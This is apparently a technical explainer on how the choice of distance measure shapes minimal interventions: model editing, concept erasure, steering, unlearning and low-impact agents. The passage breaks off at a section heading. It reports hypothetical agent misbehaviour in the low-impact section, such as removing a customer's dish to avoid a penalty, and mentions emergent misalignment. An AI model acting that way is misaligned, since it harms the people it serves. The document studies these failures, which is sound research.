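# How the choice of distance measure defines a minimal intervention in AI alignment

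## What "change as little as possible" leaves undecided

In AI alignment, a minimal intervention is the change that achieves a stated goal at the least distance from a stated reference point. Researchers want such changes because a trained model already does thousands of things acceptably, and they would like to correct one without altering the rest. But "least distance" is undefined until someone chooses a way to measure distance, and there are many. Two engineers who agree on the model, the goal and the wish to change as little as possible can still make different changes if they measure distance differently.

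Five families of techniques aim to change as little as possible. Model editing changes some of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as where a certain person works. Its answers to all other questions should stay the same. Concept erasure alters a model's representations, the vectors it computes on the way to an output, so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a concept such as gender from them. It should preserve everything else the representations encode.

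Activation steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds a vector to its activations, the internal vectors it computes as it runs. This can make the model terser, for example, or more likely to refuse. Its other behaviours should not change. Unlearning updates a trained model to remove the influence of part of its training data, the forget set. The model's behaviour on a second body of data, the retain set, should stay the same.

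Low-impact agents are meant to keep their changes to the world small, so designers subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it disturbs its surroundings. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a robot carrying a box across a room should deliver it without knocking over the vases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this older work to language-model agents that use tools. Researchers have mostly looked for such damage when evaluating these agents and have seldom trained against it.

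The common worry is side effects, meaning any unintended change, whether or not the distance measure captures it. Steering, at least, normally causes them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models toward about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and used a separate model to score the results on 67 behaviours. Steering toward each behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. This suggests that the length of the added vector is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour.

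### One template, four choices

The five techniques look quite different in code, but most of them solve a version of one problem:

```
minimise D(new, old), subject to: new achieves the goal
```

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) applies this to steering. A language model computes its next-word probabilities from a vector λ₀, and steering replaces λ₀ with the closest vector λ, measured by a distance D, that meets a goal. The goal uses a linear probe β, a direction whose dot product with λ scores how strongly some concept is present. That score must equal a chosen value c, so β·λ = c. If D is straight-line distance, the solution is to add a multiple of β to λ₀, which is what ordinary steering does. Park and colleagues see no reason why that should be the correct distance, and they use another. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of the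 same name, also looks for the smallest change, but it requires that no linear classifier predict the concept from the new representation better than a constant guess would.

Other work adds the distance to the objective as a penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the general objective of model editing as the error on the new facts plus a multiple of the change on everything else. Krakovna and colleagues likewise give their agent its task reward minus β times a deviation. A penalty allows trades that a strict condition forbids. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, however large the reward, because it cannot restore the broken eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can justify breaking the eggs, while saving a few seconds does not justify walking through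 a vase. The multiplier must also be chosen, but it only determines how much of the goal to give up per unit of distance, not how to define distance.

That takes four further choices:

- the object to compare, which may be weights, activations, outputs or states of the world;
- the measure D to apply to it;
- the reference point, the "old" in the template;
- the inputs or situations to average over.

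The goal of changing as little as possible leaves all four choices open. Krakovna and colleagues argue this for two of them, the reference point and the measure, and trace different kinds of bad behaviour in their agents to each.

### The measures

The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length of a vector. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it weights every direction equally. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

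A weighted norm gives some directions more weight than others. It replaces the sum of squares with vᵀMv, where M is a matrix of weights. If M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 9, a unit step along the first axis has length 1 and a unit step along the second has length 3.

One common source for M is the second-moment matrix, the average of x times its own transpose over typical inputs x. If the inputs (1, 3) and (1, −3) occur equally often, this average is diag(1, 9), where the 9 reflects the inputs' large values along the second axis. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use such a matrix to set the penalty on a steering step, and object that standard methods implicitly penalize every direction equally.

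When the object is a model's output, D has to compare probability distributions, and the usual measure is KL divergence, one of a larger family known as f-divergences:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over the possible outputs y.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the original model answers yes or no with probability 0.5 each, and the new model with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence, KL(original ‖ new), averages over the original model's outputs and comes to 1.61 (in natural logarithms). The reverse, KL(new ‖ original), averages over the new model's outputs and comes to 0.64. Forward KL becomes very large when the new model almost never does something the original did often, and reverse KL when the new model often does something the original almost never did. Liu and colleagues use the forward direction to measure how far an edit has disturbed unrelated answers,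 while *CALIBURN* (2026) describes the reverse direction as the usual penalty in unlearning.

States of the world have no obvious coordinates, so researchers working on low-impact AI often measure the distance between two states by how hard it is to get from one to the other. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ under the best available policy, where N is the number of steps it takes to reach y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81. Once a vase has shattered, the state in which it was intact has reachability 0.

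### A worked example

A linear model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), outputs the dot product w·x on an input x. Suppose we want to raise its output on the input q = (1, 1) by exactly 1. The change d to the weights must then satisfy q·d = 1, or d₁ + d₂ = 1. Infinitely many changes satisfy this equation, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (7, −6).

The smallest change d that satisfies d₁ + d₂ = 1 depends on the distance measure. The smallest change in the Euclidean norm minimises d₁² + d₂². Substituting d₂ = 1 − d₁ and setting the derivative 2d₁ − 2(1 − d₁) to zero gives d = (0.5, 0.5). If the distance is weighted by M = diag(1, 9), the smallest change minimises d₁² + 9d₂² instead. The derivative is then 2d₁ − 18(1 − d₁), which is zero at d₁ = 0.9, so d = (0.9, 0.1). In general, the change that minimises dᵀMd subject to qᵀd = 1 is d = M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q). Here q = (1, 1), and M is the identity matrix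 in the Euclidean case.

| Change d | Squared Euclidean length | Cost under M |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.9 |

Each change is minimal only by its own measure. The Euclidean change measures almost three times the minimum under M, and the change chosen under M has a squared Euclidean length 64% above the minimum.

If M comes from the two inputs above, each value in the last column is the average squared change in the model's outputs on those inputs. Suppose they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the model has to go on handling both. The change (0.5, 0.5) moves its outputs on them by 2 and −1, a mean square of 2.5. The change (0.9, 0.1) moves them by 1.2 and 0.6, a mean square of 0.9, so it is the better choice for preserving those two outputs. The case for the first change is that two inputs may be a bad sample of what the model will receive. If the inputs spread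 equally in all directions, the same calculation gives squared Euclidean length, up to a constant factor. An equal spread is a defensible guess for someone who knows nothing about the inputs.

For some problems, the choice of M makes no difference. *LEACE* proves that, for linear erasure, a single transformation minimises the mean squared edit under every weighted norm.

### Inputs, reference points and objects

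If the two other inputs are instead (3, 1) and (3, −1), the second-moment matrix becomes diag(9, 1) and the minimal change flips to (0.1, 0.9), although the goal and the formula are the same. Something similar happens in real language models. The editing algorithms MEMIT and AlphaEdit build a matrix of this kind from sample text, by convention Wikipedia, and *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the text affects the edit only through that matrix. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, the model Qwen3-8B still scored 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the matrix was built from text the model itself had generated, but only 10.9% when it was built from Wikipedia. The paper's explanation is that encyclopaedic prose barely uses some of the directions that mathematics and code depend on, so the editor could make large changes in those directions while the measured change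 stayed small.

The choice of reference point also causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the agent is penalised for departures from the starting state. A customer eating a dish is an irreversible departure, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead measure from a world in which the signal that switches the AI on never arrives. They concede that, taken literally, this gives every action a large impact, because any difference compounds until particles everywhere are in different places. Part of their remedy is to compare a very large number of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, instead of the positions of particles.

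Unlearning researchers disagree about which reference point should define the term. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for methods that bring a model close to one retrained from scratch without the forget set. They accept several distances as reasonable, but only that one baseline. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models, and states the goal as forgetting the forget set while preserving everything else. In practice, according to *CALIBURN*, "everything else" usually means the original model's behaviour on retain data. A skill learned from the forget set is present in the original model but may be absent from the retrained one.

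"Change as little as possible" does not specify which property of the model to preserve. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares two penalties on distance from the original aligned model during fine-tuning. One is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, and the other is the squared Euclidean distance between their activations at every fifth layer.

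Whether one compares weights or outputs can matter a good deal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks by several methods and looked for what best predicted the loss of older skills. The size of the weight change did not predict it consistently. The forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, was a better predictor, with a quadratic curve accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52 (about 27% of the variation on a straight-line fit), and cases where a larger KL went with less forgetting. Its KL estimates rest on 100 examples, which may account for part of the gap. Outputs still look better to compare than weights if the concern is forgetting, though how much better depends on the experiment.

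### What should stay fixed?

All four choices come back to this question, and the five literatures answer it differently.

- Model editors want to hold fixed the weights themselves, or else what a layer outputs on typical text.
- In concept erasure it is the whole representation, apart from whatever a linear classifier could use to recover the concept.
- Steering has no agreed answer. The default is the position of the activation vector, with every direction counting the same. Nguyen and colleagues would protect the directions that typical text uses most, and Park and colleagues the model's probabilities for everything unrelated to the concept.
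- For unlearning it is either the present model's behaviour on the retain set or the behaviour of a model that never saw the forget set.
- Designers of low-impact agents mostly accept that the state of the world will change and try to preserve options: which states remain reachable, or how well the agent could still do at some other goal (its attainable utility).

Another answer is to stop using a general-purpose distance. Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. The KL penalty suppressed it but also interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. The best results overall came from mixing safety examples into the training data, chosen by how much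 less probable they are under a misaligned model than under an aligned one. This approach aims to preserve a particular set of good behaviours, and the developer has to supply examples of them.

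## Model editing keeps weights and layer outputs close

Model editing has practical advantages. Suppose a model gives the wrong capital for Namibia. Retraining it on corrected text takes a lot of compute, and ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer can change much of its other behaviour. An engineer can instead use a formula to compute a small update to one weight matrix that makes the model answer "Windhoek" while changing the matrix's outputs on typical text as little as possible. This takes little compute, and anyone can check what the formula minimises.

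Before this formula existed, researchers edited models by fine-tuning them on the new facts while limiting how much the models changed. They disagreed about whether to limit the change in the weights or in the outputs.

### Limits on weights and limits on outputs

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) wanted to fit new facts while raising the average loss on all other facts by no more than δ. Checking all the other facts during training takes too much computation, so they limited the distance between the new weights and the original ones instead. They reasoned that the loss varies continuously with the weights, so nearby weights should give similar losses. They tried the Euclidean norm (L2) and the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single weight, and got steadier results with L∞.

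They tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, by changing 32 of about 34,000 facts. With no limit, fine-tuning a single layer taught the model roughly 80% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 50.5% to between 0.4% and 15%, depending on the layer. With an L∞ limit on the last layer, it got 78% of the changed facts right and still got 43% of the others. The size of the limit mattered a lot. In a version of BERT that started at 29% accuracy, the first layer gave these results:

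| Largest change allowed to any weight | Changed facts correct | Other facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 58% | 24% |
| 0.004 | 71% | 18% |

Zhu and colleagues also worked out the weighted norm that their original problem implies. If the model is at a minimum of its loss on the other facts, a small weight change raises that loss by a quadratic expression whose matrix is the Fisher metric. This norm approximates KL divergence for small changes, so it penalizes changes to weights that the predictions depend on. In their experiments, an approximate Fisher metric did no better than L∞, but they left a detailed study for later, so this is weak evidence against using the Fisher metric.

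De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, objected to measuring distance in weights because a tiny weight change can alter many outputs. They trained a second network to produce the weight change for each edit, and compared limiting the L2 size of that change with limiting the forward KL divergence from the original model's predictions on other inputs. They also reported results for fine-tuning under Zhu and colleagues' L∞ limit.

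| Method | Fact-checking: edits made | Fact-checking: other predictions kept | Questions: edits made | Questions: other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained editor, L2 constraint | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.1% | 46.7% |
| Trained editor, KL constraint | 98.8% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, L∞ limit | 100% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 95.6% |

The two versions of the trained editor differ only in the constraint, so they are the fair comparison, and the KL version did much better. On the fact-checking task, which has two possible answers, the L2 version kept fewer predictions than coin flips would. But the L∞ row shows that a limit on weights can preserve most predictions, although on question answering about a fifth of the edits failed. The experiment is good evidence against an L2 constraint on this kind of editor, but weaker evidence against weight limits in general.

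### Keys and values

Most later model editing methods change the weights of one layer, or a few, and measure how much that layer's output changes.

This relies on a 1972 result, recounted in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), that any linear map can serve as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors and returns the second when given the first. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, contains a feed-forward block that ends by multiplying by a matrix W. In model editing, the key k is the vector that enters W, and the value v = Wk is the vector that leaves it. Roughly, the key encodes the text's subject and the value encodes what the model has stored about it.

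ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), edits a fact in two stages. To change a question's answer from "France" to "England", it first records the key k at the last word of the question's subject and uses gradient descent to find a value v_new that would make the model answer "England" if the layer produced it. The second stage changes the layer's weights W so that the layer produces v_new when it receives k.

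### Deriving the ROME update

Many matrices send k to v_new. ROME picks the one whose outputs on typical keys differ least from the old ones. If ΔW is the change to W, the problem is

```
minimise the average of ‖ΔW x‖² over typical keys x, subject to: ΔW k = v_new − v_old
```

where v_old = Wk. This is the earlier two-weight problem repeated for each row of the matrix. Take one row of ΔW and call it d. It changes one entry of the output, by d·x on a key x. The average of (d·x)² over typical keys is dᵀCd, where C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. The goal fixes d·k at some number r, the required change in that entry. The earlier formula for the least-cost change, with C for M and k for q and scaled by r, gives

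```
d = r · C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)
```

Stacking the rows gives the whole update:

```
ΔW = (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)
```

It is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. (Weighting some output entries more heavily than others would not alter it.)

In the two-dimensional example, where C = diag(1, 9) and k = (1, 1), a row that must raise its output by 1 changes by (0.9, 0.1), as before. If the layer has a second output that must fall by 2, that output's row changes by −2 times the same vector, or (−1.8, −0.2). The mean squared change in the layer's output on the two typical inputs is then 4.5. The update with the least Euclidean length, whose rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1), would give a mean squared change of 12.5.

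By the same algebra, the smallest disturbance an edit can cause is ‖v_new − v_old‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k), as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ManiEdit*. If a key points in a direction that typical text rarely uses, kᵀC⁻¹k is large and the disturbance is small. In the example, changing the output by 1 for the key (1, 0) causes a disturbance of 1, while the same change for the key (0, 1) causes a disturbance of 9. When editing long passages, their method looks for the words whose keys allow the least disturbance and places the edits there. The disturbance is measured only on the text used to compute C, so the same edits could disturb other text more.

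ROME's claim to minimality applies only to its second stage, which takes v_new as given. The search for v_new uses a different measure. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this search as minimising the loss on the new answer plus a multiple of a KL divergence, which discourages changes to what the model predicts about the subject in general. A ROME edit therefore involves two distance measures, one on predictions and one on a single layer's output, and the combined edit is not guaranteed to be minimal by either.

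These methods work well for one edit at a time. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, starting from the unedited model each time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, and in 80.3% when they rephrased the prompt. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable than the newly inserted one 88.7% of the time. Finding the new values for 1,000 facts takes under eight minutes on a single graphics processor.

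### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit count as free

ROME must make the edit in full, whatever it disturbs. MEMIT, which largely the same researchers built for making many edits at once, relaxes this. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, set the objectives side by side. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new facts plus λ times the disturbance to the old ones, so it can fall short on an edit if completing it would disturb too much. For one layer the solution is

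```
ΔW = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹
```

where the columns of K are the keys to edit and those of R are the changes wanted in their values. With a single key, the update points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter. It delivers a fraction s/(λ + s) of the requested change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the example s is 10/9, so with λ = 1 the update delivers only 53% of the change, and with λ = 0.1 it delivers 92%.

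*AlphaEdit* (2024) makes preservation the strict condition instead. It projects the update onto the null space of the keys to be preserved, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them, so the update doesn't change those keys' outputs. Taken literally, this would rule out any edit in the example, because (1, 3) and (1, −3) span the plane. In practice, null-space editors freeze only the directions that typical keys use more than some threshold. A threshold between 1 and 9 freezes the second axis and leaves the first free, so the edit becomes (1, 0).

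| Method | Change to the row | Change on k (goal: 1) | Changes on the two typical inputs | Mean squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 1.2 and 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.47, 0.05) | 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.32 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit, projection only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

ROME and MEMIT penalize a change in any direction in proportion to how much typical keys use that direction, so a change goes unpenalized only if they never use it. AlphaEdit's projection allows changes in some directions without penalty and forbids them in all others. It allows the edit (1, 0), even though this moves both typical outputs by the full amount of the edit. The argument for such a rule is that real key spaces have thousands of dimensions, many of them nearly unused, so there may be room to make an edit without affecting anything that matters. Kwon and colleagues' results with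 Wikipedia showed that the amount of room depends on the sample of text.

The room for an edit also shrinks as more has to be preserved. Liang and colleagues consider a model that must be edited in several domains, such as general facts, safety-related behaviour and sentiment classification. An update that preserves all of them has to lie in every domain's null space. If keys have ten dimensions, and one domain uses the first six while another uses the last six, each domain alone leaves four directions free, but together they leave none. Part of the remedy in *MuEdit* is to stop protecting some of the directions that a conflicting domain uses, which creates room by treating those directions as less important.

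In practice, the soft penalties also leave edits incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that when AlphaEdit spread its edits over five layers of Llama-3-8B, about a third of the requested change did not reach the deepest edited layer. They attribute part of the loss to the preservation terms and part to distortion between layers. Scaling up the updates made more edits succeed but damaged more neighbouring facts, and no single scale improved both edit success and the preservation of those facts.

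### Why small edits add up

Each of these updates is measured from the weights at the time of the edit, so the reference point moves with every edit. A linear model with two weights shows the problem. The weights start at w = (0, 0), and distance is measured with the Euclidean norm. The first edit requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 1), and the smallest change that achieves this is (0.5, 0.5). A later edit requires an output of 1 on (1, 0). The model already outputs 0.5 there, so the smallest further change is (0.5, 0), which brings the weights to (1, 0.5). This breaks the first edit, because the output on (1, 1) is now 1.5. The weights (1, 0) would satisfy both requirements and are closer to the start, at a squared distance of 1 instead of 1.25.

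Liu, Zhu and colleagues derive how the weights grow under such a sequence. With C set to the identity matrix, the update is (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖². Expanding the squared norm of W + ΔW gives the old squared norm, plus ‖v_new − v_old‖² / ‖k‖², plus twice (v_new − v_old)·v_old / ‖k‖². Most of this cancels, leaving

```
‖W after‖² = ‖W before‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²
```

An edit therefore enlarges the matrix exactly when the new value is longer than the old one. The two edits above add (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 and (1 − 0.25)/1 = 0.75, which gives the 1.25. The identity also holds for a general C if the norms are weighted to match, so choosing a better C doesn't remove the problem. (A larger norm is not the same as a greater distance from the original weights, but it implies one. If the norm has grown by 10, the weights have moved by at least 10.)

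Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that larger weights lead to longer new values, so the growth, which might be harmless if it were slow, speeds up as edits accumulate. The search for v_new starts from v_old, which the enlarged matrix has already lengthened, and adds a correction. Averaged over many edits, ‖v_new‖² rose faster with ‖W‖² than ‖v_old‖² did. The identity then implies that ‖W‖² grows by a roughly constant factor per edit, which is exponential growth. The paper's measurements of MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J fit an exponential closely.

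Performance collapsed as the norm grew. Collapse here means that a combined score for success, rephrasing and neighbouring facts fell to 60 or below. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT reached that point after about 400 single edits and AlphaEdit after about 4,000. By the end of the full series of 20,877 edits, MEMIT's success rate had fallen to 51%, which is chance level for a comparison of two answers, from 98% on isolated edits. Scores on general language tasks also fell to near zero, typically within 4,000 edits. Results vary by model, though. After 19,086 AlphaEdit edits from another dataset, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 97% of the edited questions correctly.

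Limiting the size of each edit does not necessarily help, because a thousand steps of length 0.01 in the same direction still cover a distance of 10. PRUNE and RECT, two editors that restrict the updates in other ways, also collapsed at about 400 edits on Llama-3-8B. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead rescale every v_new to the typical length of new values in the unedited model. This one-line change delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit did not collapse within the 20,877 edits. It barely reduced performance on isolated edits.

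This is good evidence that growing values cause much of the collapse, but weaker evidence that the edited model stays close to the original. Even with rescaling, the model favoured the correct answer on neighbouring subjects only 60% of the time by the end of the series, down from 90% before any edits.

### Bringing back the original weights

A more direct remedy is to measure from the original model throughout. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, propose RLSEdit, which at every step solves for the weights that minimise

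```
error on all edits so far + a · ‖W − W₀‖² + b · (change in output on a set of anchor keys)
```

where W₀ is the original matrix. The middle term revives the weight distance that De Cao and colleagues had argued against, this time alongside a measure of outputs. The two terms cover for each other's gaps. Anchor keys cannot register a change in directions they never use, whereas the weight distance charges for movement in every direction. Making b infinite would turn the preservation of the anchors into a strict condition, much like AlphaEdit's.

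For the two edits in the last example, with a = 0.1 and no anchors, this objective gives the weights (0.92, 0.08). The outputs on the two edited inputs are then 0.99 and 0.92, instead of 1.5 and 1. The order of the edits makes no difference because the objective includes all of them together. RLSEdit uses a standard matrix identity to update the previous solution, so the time an update takes does not depend on how many edits came before.

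Wang and colleagues also prove that the distance from W₀ is at most 1/a times the size of the combined correction that all the edits require of the original model. This bound can grow as edits arrive, because the combined correction can grow. In tests of 10,000 edits on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, RLSEdit had lower error on new edits, less weight drift and less change on the anchors than AlphaEdit or MEMIT. It also did better on reasoning and programming tests, which is more informative because RLSEdit is built to minimise the first three quantities but not to improve scores on those tests.

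*ManiEdit* keeps ROME's penalty for changing the layer's outputs on typical keys and applies it to each new step, but does not penalize the total distance from W₀. It applies the null-space condition only to the keys of past edits, so that new edits do not overwrite earlier ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit's threshold freezes too many directions and leaves too little room for the edit, and that a graded penalty better protects what the model learned in training.

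| Method | What it keeps close | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit with rescaled values | The length of each new value, to that in the original model | 20,877 single facts | No collapse, against about 4,000 edits without rescaling |
| RLSEdit | The weights and the anchor outputs, to the original | 10,000 single facts | More successful edits and better general abilities than the editors it was compared with |
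| ManiEdit | Outputs on typical keys, at each step | 500 long passages | Most general tasks within 1–2% of the unedited model; rival methods collapsed within 100–200 edits |

The tests differ in length and in the kind of text, so we can't use them to rank the three methods. All three improve on their predecessors by penalising something that the earlier measures did not. Only RLSEdit penalises the total distance from the original weights, but the success of the other two suggests that there are other ways to keep a long series of edits stable.

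### Related facts

A more basic objection is that keeping sampled keys fixed gives little information about the facts most closely related to the edit. Researchers call an edit's consequences for related facts ripple effects. Edits fail to update some related facts that should change and alter others that should stay the same.

ROME's update gives the size of the unwanted changes at the edited layer. On some other key k′, the output moves by

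```
(v_new − v_old) · (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)
```

In the running example, the key (1, 0.9) is very close to the edited key (1, 1) and receives 99% of the change, while the key (1, −9) receives none. Some of this spillover is useful, because a rephrased question has a similar key and should get the new answer. But ROME reads the key at the last word of the subject, so a different question about the same subject can also have nearly the same key. Changing the model's answer about who is president of the United States may then disturb its answer about the country's capital. When the keys are almost identical, no choice of C can prevent this, because the fraction is always close to 1.

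Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tested this with 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. For each edit, they checked one unrelated fact about the same subject and one about something else. The four editing methods they tried, including ROME and AlphaEdit, damaged facts about the same subject markedly more than the other facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how editors sample what to preserve, because broad text such as Wikipedia contains few of the facts most at risk from any particular edit. Their own method trains a small network to split the representation of a subject into a part that concerns the edited fact and a part that does not, then holds the second part fixed. This protected facts about the same subject considerably better, with comparable success on the edits.

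The opposite failure, where a fact should change and doesn't, appears even in very simple cases. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, an edit to the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle does not carry over to the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing both takes two edits. (The paper presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and does not recommend it for large-scale use.)

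Edited models have more trouble with longer chains of inference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested them on MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions require combining edited facts with others. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit answered 16.2% correctly, MEMIT 14.5% and ROME 3.3%. Rescaling the new values prevented a later collapse in accuracy. It was still 17.5% after 3,000 edits, when the other methods had fallen to almost zero, but it never exceeded 20%. Some of the shortfall may come from the general difficulty of multi-step questions, which the models might also get wrong when they learned the facts in training. Still, stopping the weights from growing clearly does not make a model draw the consequences of an edit.

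A better distance measure would not fix this on its own. Under any of the measures above, a change in the answer to a related question counts as a disturbance, even if the new fact implies the new answer. De Cao and colleagues define the task so that a prediction may change if the revised fact bears on it, but in practice they penalise changes on a sample of all other inputs. Someone therefore has to supply the facts that should change and include them in the goal.

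The paper's results show how much this matters for rephrased questions, the easiest case. When only the first layer was fine-tuned on the fact-checking task, every edit succeeded and the model kept 99.4% of its other predictions, but the new answer appeared for only 42% of paraphrases. With the trained editor and the KL constraint, it appeared for 83%, and adding paraphrases to the editor's training goal raised this to 95%.

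## Concept erasure keeps representations close

Model editing requires someone to list the facts that should change, but some problems don't involve specific facts. Suppose a company uses a language model's representations of people's biographies to suggest jobs, and does not want the suggestions to depend on gender. Gender could affect any suggestion, so correcting a single one would not be enough. Concept erasure instead changes the representations so that no linear classifier can use them to predict gender.

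The guarantee covers every linear classifier, including ones nobody has trained yet, and the engineer does not need to retrain the model or know how it uses gender. But replacing every representation with zeros would give the same guarantee. Erasure is useful because it also aims to leave the rest of the representation alone, and that goal depends on a distance measure.

### What a linear classifier can use

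A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a representation by a weight and adds up the results. Linear guardedness means that no such classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* requires this for every convex loss function, a class that includes the usual losses for linear and logistic regression, and proves that two simpler conditions are equivalent to it:

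- the average representation is the same for every class, such as women and men;
- every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the class label.

Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score for a class is its score on the class's average representation. If the averages are equal, both classes therefore get the same average score. Under a convex loss, replacing varying scores with their average never increases the average loss, so the classifier can't do better than a constant guess. But if the averages differ, a classifier with a small weight along the difference between them does better than the constant guess. The covariance condition follows because an entry's covariance with the label is the frequency of the class times the gap between the class average and the overall average.

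This makes erasure a problem in linear algebra. Let Σ_XZ be the list of covariances between the entries of x and the concept z. The map x → Ax + b turns these covariances into AΣ_XZ, so it erases the concept exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that moves the data least:

```
minimise the average of ‖Ax + b − x‖², subject to: Cov(Ax + b, z) = 0
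```

### A worked example

In one example, two features, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The concept z is +1 or −1 and covaries only with x₁. A dataset that fits this description has four equally common points, one for each combination of x₂ = ±1 and z = ±1, with x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.6z.

| Concept z | Original | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
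| +1 | (1.4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |
| −1 | (0.2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |
| +1 | (−0.2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −1) |
| −1 | (−1.4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −1) |

Here Σ_XZ = (0.6, 0), so the constraint lets the new features depend on x₂ in any way, but not on x₁. Orthogonal projection satisfies this by setting x₁ to 0 and leaving x₂ as it was. The mean squared change is then the variance of x₁, which is 1. Replacing x₁ with ax₂, for any number a, also satisfies the constraint, and the mean squared change is a² − 1.6a + 1. This is lowest at a = 0.8, where it equals 0.36.

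LEACE therefore keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts and removes the remainder, which is 0.6z in this example. The first two points differ only in the concept, and LEACE moves both to the midpoint between them. The best eraser need not be an orthogonal projection, because the constraint fixes the direction that the map discards but not the line on which the results must fall. Earlier researchers had assumed otherwise because an orthogonal projection gives the nearest point on a given line.

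The general formula is

```
r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)
```

where μ is the mean of the data. The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it rescales and mixes the features until every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Q projects onto the direction WΣ_XZ, the only one that still covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For the point (1.4, 1), whitening gives (1.34, 0.45). The concept's direction in the whitened space is (0.89, −0.45), and the point's component along it has length 1. Unwhitening that component gives (0.6, 0), and subtracting this from the original point leaves (0.8, 1). (Each output feature is its own least-squares problem, which is why the same map is optimal under every weighted norm.)

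The two erasers preserve the same information, since anyone who knows x₂ can compute either result. They differ in how well the rest of the model works afterward. If a later layer uses x₁ without retraining, orthogonal projection always gives it 0, whereas LEACE gives it a value within 0.6 of the original.

### Early tests on gender and grammar

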